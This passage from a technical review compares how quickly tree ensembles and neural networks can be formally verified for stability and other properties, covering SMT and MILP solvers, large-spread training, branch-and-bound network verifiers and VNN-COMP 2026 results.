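The SMT method was more precise in 36.3% of cases on a second set of queries, which also limited the total change and required a confident prediction. This result is weaker because the clique method had to ignore these extra conditions, which made the attacker's problem easier.

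They also compared plain Z3 with their improvements on 50 queries about a model that predicts YouTube views from the words in a video's title and description. Splitting the input range eliminated all the timeouts there. The queries left most words free, so removing unreachable leaves beforehand helped less than on digits.

None of these studies compares the running time of an SMT solver with that of VoTE, Silva or the clique method on identical stability queries. VeriGB's times can't be compared with theirs either, because its models, values of ε and hardware were different. The clearest timing evidence against SMT comes from the search for glitches, where a MILP solver answered almost every query and Z3 answered very few. However, that search involves three copies of the model, and the difference could be smaller for a stability check, which involves only one.

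### Training choices and verification time

The training method also affects how long a model takes to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight training methods on six datasets, verifying the models with Kantchelian and colleagues' formulation and the MILP solver SCIP on a single processor core. For each dataset, the slowest models took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest.

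Ordinary random forests took about ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted models, which agrees with VoTE's results despite a different verification method and mostly different data. But the boosted models were less accurate on most of the datasets, and the researchers had tuned each type separately, so the models differed in size.

Two methods for training robust forests, Groot and Robust RF, produced stable models in seconds at most, but verifying these models took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. For Robust Boost, Andriushchenko and Hein's training method, verification was about ten times faster than training. Both times matter when developers tune a model for stability, because they have to train and verify every candidate. On the fraud dataset, for example, Robust Boost took 2,823 seconds to train and Groot took 2.5 seconds, so Groot could still be faster overall despite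 its slower verification.

### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Another approach changes the model instead of the verifier. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) train "large-spread" ensembles. If an attacker can change each feature by up to *k*, different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be more than 2*k* apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

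A feature that can move by *k* in either direction covers a range of width 2*k*, which is too narrow to contain thresholds from two trees. Changing the feature can therefore affect at most one tree, so the worst reachable leaves of different trees never conflict. The verifier can find each tree's worst reachable leaf separately and add up the values. This makes the quick bound exact when it is restricted to reachable leaves, and the check takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

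The two-tree model has thresholds on *x*₁ at 3 in one tree and 4 in the other, so it meets the condition only if *k* is below 0.5. With *k* = 0.6 and *x*₁ = 3.5, the permitted range is 2.9 to 4.1, which includes both thresholds. If *x*₂ is 4, tree 1 can reach +2 and tree 2 can reach +3, but not on the same input, so the sum of 5 is again too high.

If the attacker has a total budget across all features, verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. Suppose an attacker may change three features. Changing all three in one tree would shift the score by 5, while changing one in a second tree and two in a third would shift it by 3 each, or 6 together. Choosing the best set of attacks is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table of the best shift for each number of trees and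 each budget. This is fast when the budget is a small whole number. For distances with many decimal places, they round in the attacker's favour, which can cause false alarms but no false proofs.

They implemented the restriction in LightGBM. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees may not use any threshold too close to it. They tested the method on three two-class problems: images of T-shirts and dresses, the digits 2 and 6, and web spam. When the limit on changes applied to each feature separately, accuracy matched that of ordinary boosted models to the nearest percentage point. When it applied to the number of changed features or to the sum of the changes, accuracy fell by at most three points, from 99% to 96% on web spam.

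Verifying 500 clothing images at the largest *k* took 4 seconds for the large-spread model, while Silva took 3,448 seconds for an ordinary model with the same number of trees and nodes. For web spam the times were 4 and 2,142 seconds, but on digits Silva was as fast or faster, at 1 to 4 seconds against 3 to 13. Because the models differed, these times reflect the combined effect of the restriction and the new algorithm.

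The restriction may be more limiting on other data. On a feature that runs from 0 to 1, with *k* = 0.05, thresholds from different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can test that feature. A dataset with four features, like Kumar's earthquake data, would then allow at most 40 trees. The three test problems had 254 or 784 features, which allowed many more trees, and the values of *k* for the limit on each feature were at most 0.03. Developers must also choose *k* before training, so the method can't help with a model already in use.

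### When an SMT solver is still the better choice

Tree-specific methods are fast because they handle only boxes, but many realistic requirements are not box-shaped. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, must be non-negative and add up to at most 6. One leaf requires *x*₁ ≥ 4, and a leaf in a different tree requires *x*₂ ≥ 4. The two leaves overlap, and each contains permitted inputs, but no permitted input reaches both because *x*₁ + *x*₂ would be at least 8. Checking pairs of leaves for overlap is therefore not enough, and a tree-specific program would need an additional solver for the linear condition, whereas an SMT solver can handle it as another constraint in the formula.

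MILP can also handle linear conditions, and it may be faster for comparing several copies of the model. But rules with many alternatives, exceptions and implications need additional variables and constraints in MILP, whereas SMT can express them directly. MILP solvers also normally use floating-point arithmetic and allow tiny constraint violations, while Z3 uses exact fractions for linear conditions. The difference matters when an input's score is very close to the cut-off.

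The questions can vary widely. Devos and colleagues, for example, searched the YouTube model for a title of fewer than 12 words for which adding one word changes the predicted number of views a hundredfold. They required the title to include "night", "talk" and "show", and the solver found one where adding "remix" raised the prediction from 200,000 views to 30 million.

Researchers used a football model to ask whether a backward pass in midfield, followed by one more action, could lead to more than a 10% chance of scoring soon. The solver proved that two passes could not, but found several sequences of a pass and a dribble that could. Listing every rule of football in advance is difficult, including obvious ones such as the ban on taking penalties by hand. The researchers could start with a few rules and add more whenever the solver returned an impossible sequence.

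An off-the-shelf solver also suits people who are still deciding what to check. Kumar used one to test physical rules and could change a rule by editing the formula. VoTE's separate property checker offers some of the same freedom, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check ten requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But someone has to write a checker that can decide from a range of outputs whether a property holds for a whole box of inputs, which takes more thought than stating the rule.

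The search can still be slow despite this flexibility. On a 30-tree income model, Devos and colleagues looked for two people who differ only in sex and get opposite predictions, each with a confidence of at least *p*. The solver found such pairs for *p* up to 0.8 and proved that none exist above 0.85. Between those values, it had no answer after 20 minutes.

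## How this compares with verifying neural networks

In 2021, Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning targeted trained neural networks. These networks pass their input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by trained weights, adds them up with a constant and applies a simple function to the total. Tree ensembles have a reputation for being easier to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, for example, states that exact verification is generally possible for tree models but not for state-of-the-art networks.

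### From small networks to Reluplex

Pulina and Tacchella applied SMT solvers to neural networks in 2010. Their networks used curved activation functions (the functions neurons apply to their summed inputs), which linear arithmetic cannot express, so they gave the solver an approximation of the network and refined it when necessary. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out, Pulina and Tacchella also defined a stability property much like the one for trees, except that they described the noise by a single number instead of one number per feature. They concluded that verifying networks of realistic size was still an open challenge. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues encoded a network that balances an inverted pendulum, together with the pendulum's equations of motion, but could not verify the properties they had chosen.

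Progress came with a simpler activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues extended the simplex procedure to handle ReLUs in a solver called Reluplex (2017). Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function, repairs such pairs one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a pair needs repeated repair. The team used it on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons in six layers.

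Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some queries never finished. Einziger and colleagues considered the method's main weakness to be its inability to handle thousands of ReLU neurons. In the same year as Reluplex, Ehlers combined a modified SAT solver with a linear-programming solver and narrowed the search by adding a linear approximation of the whole network.

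### One neuron beside one split

A tree with a single test and a single ReLU neuron both become a choice between two alternatives:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tree:}\quad &(x_1<3 \wedge w=2)\ \vee\ (x_1\ge 3 \wedge w=-1)\\
\text{neuron:}\quad &z=2x_1-x_2+1\ \wedge\ [(z<0 \wedge y=0)\ \vee\ (z\ge 0 \wedge y=z)]
\end{aligned}$$

A tree's condition compares one feature with a constant, so a program can tell whether two conditions contradict each other by comparing two numbers. A neuron's condition involves a weighted sum, so the program has to solve a system of inequalities to find out whether two or more conditions can hold together. In later layers, the sum also depends on which case applies to each earlier neuron.

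Once a verifier has chosen one leaf in every tree, the ensemble's output is constant over a box of inputs, and the verifier only needs to compare that constant with the requirement. In a neural network, choosing a sign for every neuron leaves a linear function that can still vary over a region with slanted sides, so the verifier must solve a linear program to find the function's maximum there. Each linear program is fairly quick to solve, but a search may need a great many.

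The number of possible cases also grows more slowly with the tests in a tree than with the neurons in a network. A tree with 31 tests has 32 leaves, because each input goes through only the tests on its own path. A network evaluates every neuron on every input, so 31 neurons allow up to 2³¹ combinations of signs, or about two billion. An ensemble reaches such numbers only by combining leaves from different trees.

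Worst-case complexity does not separate the two problems. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Kantchelian and colleagues had done for tree ensembles. In the proof for ensembles, a small tree represents the clause "*a* or not *b* or *c*". A single neuron can do the same job:

$$\max(0,\ b-a-c)$$

If the variables are 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. But a network's inputs can take fractional values, so the construction needs two more neurons per variable to detect them. For example, max(0, *a*) − max(0, 2*a* − 1) is 0 at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and positive in between. Trees don't need these extra neurons because their thresholds already turn each feature into a yes or a no. Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, to test whether verifiers give the right answers.

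### How tight the cheap bounds are

A quick upper bound on an ensemble's output is the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. Each tree's maximum is exact, so any looseness comes from adding them. In a network, an approximation in one layer feeds into the next, so the error can build up with depth. But network verifiers can bound a neuron by straight lines instead of constants, which keeps some information about the input.

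Take the small network

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1), \qquad -1\le x\le 2$$

whose true maximum is 1. The first neuron outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, so the simplest bound is 2. A better method draws a line above the first neuron and a line below the second:

$$\max(0,x)\le \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1), \qquad \max(0,x-1)\ge \alpha(x-1)$$

The second inequality holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. The bound on *y* is still 2 when α = 0 or α = 1, but when α = 2/3 the terms in *x* cancel and the bound falls to 4/3.

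That is not yet enough to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, but one split on the sign of the first neuron completes the proof. If *x* is negative, both neurons output 0. If *x* is at least 0, the first neuron outputs exactly *x*, and α = 1 gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

Both kinds of bound become exact when the input region is small enough. For trees, this happens once the region reaches only one leaf per tree, and for ReLU networks, once no neuron's input can change sign within the region. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter, whose developers supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that more of its neurons' inputs can change sign, while keeping the function the same.

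### Rounding

Trees leave less room for rounding errors than neural networks. Once a feature and its threshold are in the same number format, errors arise only when the software adds up the leaf values. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reproduced even these errors in the first version of VoTE by using the same 32-bit numbers as the training libraries and, like scikit-learn, adding the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees.

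A neural network rounds at every multiplication and addition, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the operations. But a ReLU network's output changes gradually, so a tiny error in the input has a small effect, while in a tree the same error can move a feature across a threshold and change the output abruptly.

The network competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer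 counts against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software.

### How the leading network verifiers work

The best tools now combine line-based bounds with branch and bound, splitting a problem whenever the bound is too loose and then bounding the parts. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output less than −2.5. The approximate verifier computes a margin, which proves the property if it is positive. The first margin is −2.1 and the suspected counterexample is false, so the verifier splits on the sign of one neuron. Both halves also give negative margins and false counterexamples, so it splits each again. Of the four parts, two have a margin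 of 0.4 and are safe, one has −0.3 and remains open, and the one with −1.4 contains a real counterexample.

Standard branch and bound checks the parts in the order they arise. Zhang and colleagues' tool Oliva starts with the part most likely to contain a counterexample, judged by its margin and by how often the verifier has already split it. In the example, this saves two of the seven calls to the approximate verifier. On 690 problems with digits and small photographs, Oliva was up to 80 times faster than existing tools, mainly when a counterexample existed. For trees, Veritas similarly extends the most promising combination of leaves first.

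The tool α,β-CROWN, by Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois, chooses the slopes α by gradient ascent, as we did by hand in the example above. A second set of adjustable numbers, β, brings the sign conditions from earlier splits into the bound. These calculations are mostly matrix operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many subproblems at once. For smaller networks, the tool can also use MILP.

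Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, continues the SMT approach, using a simplex-based solver and case splits on neurons. NeuralSAT follows the DPLL(T) design more closely. It guesses the signs of neurons, learns clauses from conflicts and replaces the usual arithmetic solver with one that computes approximate bounds. The distinction between SMT-based and branch-and-bound verifiers has become small, and Zhang and colleagues count Marabou among the branch-and-bound tools.

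### What network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verifiers on shared benchmarks. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, running on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned none. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, and the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

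α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, as Wyllie reported in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (2024). It settled 94% of the problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its two developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. NeuralSAT was fourth with 1,726, and Marabou did not take part. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

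| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | rules for collision warnings | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | safety over the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | stability, monotonicity, if-then rules | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | image shows a car at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
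| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | stability | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | stability | 160 of 200 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, although some had once taken days. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

These percentages do not measure how verifiable networks are in general, because the benchmarks' creators selected the problems. For CIFAR-100, for example, they removed the images that a simple bound could verify. They also simplified some of the models. They gave an object detector a much smaller core network than the original, and the two image transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly.

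The competition also exposes faulty tools. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from another established tool, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. Tree verifiers need this kind of test too, but VNN-COMP covers only neural networks. In the tree studies described so far, each group chose its own models, hardware and time limits, though some models seem to have become informal standards. For example, a diabetes model with 20 trees of five layers and an IJCNN model with 60 trees of eight layers appear in the results of both Chen and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues.

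### Direct comparisons

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) provide the most direct evidence that decision trees are easier to verify than neural networks. They trained a network to play the video game Pong, then extracted a decision tree from it to choose the moves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that an off-the-shelf SMT solver verified properties of the tree within seconds, and that the tree was significantly easier to verify than the network.

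But this is a single tree, which avoids the combinations that make ensembles hard to verify. The proof also covers only the tree. The network may still violate the property where it selects a different move, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that single trees are good enough for more demanding tasks, so they work on ensembles.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on two tasks for which Ehlers had verified neural networks, predicting vehicle collisions and recognising digits. They did not run the network verifier for comparison, and their training data differed from Ehlers's. Because training data limits how large an ensemble can grow, they generated 30,000 collision examples, ten times as many as Ehlers. The study shows that VoTE can handle these tasks, but not that verifying trees is faster than verifying networks. In 2019, they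 regretted that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and verification.

Einziger and colleagues compare VeriGB with a SAT-based verifier for binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values. Like a test in a decision tree, a neuron in such a network compares a number with a threshold and outputs one of two values, but that number is a total over many inputs. They note that the models VeriGB verified were slightly more accurate on the same handwritten digits. They report no common set of test images, limit on changes or running time, so this shows only that VeriGB could be applied to fairly accurate models.

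Photographs of German traffic signs would allow a better comparison. VNN-COMP includes binarised networks that classify them, with ε values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 and a limit of 480 seconds. VeriGB was tested on the same collection with ε values of 1, 3 and 5 and a limit of 600 seconds. The most accurate models in each evaluation reach between 96% and 97% accuracy. However, VNN-COMP uses only three images per network, compared with 860 for VeriGB, and the image sizes differ.

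None of these studies verifies a network and an ensemble of similar accuracy on the same tabular data, with the same property and time limit. That comparison would be the most useful, because developers most often have to choose between the two when working with tabular data.

### When trees are easier

A single decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network. A program can check the tree in one pass, whereas even a network with one hidden layer can encode 3-SAT. Small ensembles are also easier to verify, because a verifier can go through all their combinations of leaves.

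Trees have a further advantage when there are few features. An ensemble with 40 tests on a single feature can have at most 41 intervals with different outputs, however deep its trees are. A network with 40 neurons can have more than a million linear pieces on a single input. Two neurons are enough to build the tent-shaped function

$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Applying *T* to its own output doubles the number of pieces each time, so 20 layers of two neurons produce 2²⁰ pieces. Networks that come out of ordinary training rarely look like this, but there is no guarantee against it as there is for trees.

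Neural networks are also easier to verify in practice when they have few inputs. The competition's image-generation networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. Part of the apparent advantage of trees may therefore come from the tabular data people use them on.

The claim is doubtful for large ensembles on images. VoTE could verify digit models only by limiting the noise to small windows, and VeriGB left 60% of the images undecided for its largest model. Specialised methods do better, but deep trees still slow them down. Size also matters on tabular data. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that using a tenth of the trees in a random forest made the calculations 10 to more than 1,000 times faster on the datasets hardest to verify.

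Verification is also unsolved for image networks. In the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 127 of the 180 problems within about 30 seconds each. It proved 25 of the other 53 and left 28 unresolved. These networks differ from VeriGB's ensembles in too many ways to say which are harder to verify.

Network verifiers are also improving on properties where the allowed inputs don't form a box. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether changing five pixels to any values can alter a prediction. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. With a linear bound, the verifier doesn't need to list them, because the worst case changes the five pixels that can lower the bound most. If the result is too loose, the tool splits the sets into groups, for instance by requiring one particular pixel to be among the five. It settled 87% of the cases on fully connected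 networks, compared with 43% for the best earlier tool. Limits on the number of changed inputs also make verification hard for tree ensembles, even large-spread ones.

Trees still have the practical advantage that engineers can verify the model they intend to use, because a boosted model with 100 trees, such as Kumar's, is a realistic size for tabular data. Many neural networks in use today are far larger than any in the competition.

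### Easy to verify does not mean stable

A verifier can finish quickly because a model is not robust and counterexamples are easy to find. VeriGB reached a result for every image on its smallest digit model, but most of those results were counterexamples. Tree ensembles were also the most easily fooled models in Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison. Developers who choose trees because they are easier to verify may quickly find that their model is not robust.

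Making a model more stable can make it harder to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained their collision models on data with added noise. For a forest with 25 trees of ten layers, the share of stable test cases rose from 50.3% to 60.0%, but the time to check them rose from 286 to 904 seconds.

The same tension appears in networks trained for provable stability. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested six such networks on 10,000 images each, and α,β-CROWN exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. In one pair of networks, the narrower one was proved stable and correct on 66.0% of the images and the wider one on 60.3%. But α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The true share could therefore be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network may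 be more stable.

### Global properties and fairness

As with trees, a property that compares two unknown inputs needs two copies of the network. The competition's standard file format could not express a second copy until 2026, and participants sometimes had to build parts of a property into the network itself. The version released that year allows several networks or several copies of one network. Two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu use it, one of them for monotonicity. They belong to the competition's extended track, where α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six benchmarks. Only six tools scored in that track, compared with twelve in the regular one.

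Naik and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to verifying fairness in neural networks. One extends a local stability verifier to check global stability and individual fairness, using a linear approximation of the softmax function. The other uses an SMT solver and first removes neurons that stay inactive, much as VeriGB removes leaves that no permitted input can reach.

Measuring how much of the input space violates a property is easier for trees than for networks. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, while the volume of a region with many slanted sides is hard to compute when there are many inputs. BoxQTE can therefore calculate the violating share exactly for a small ensemble. Naik and colleagues cite a comparable method for networks, which certifies some inputs as fair and others as unfair but stops after a set number of rounds and leaves the rest undecided.
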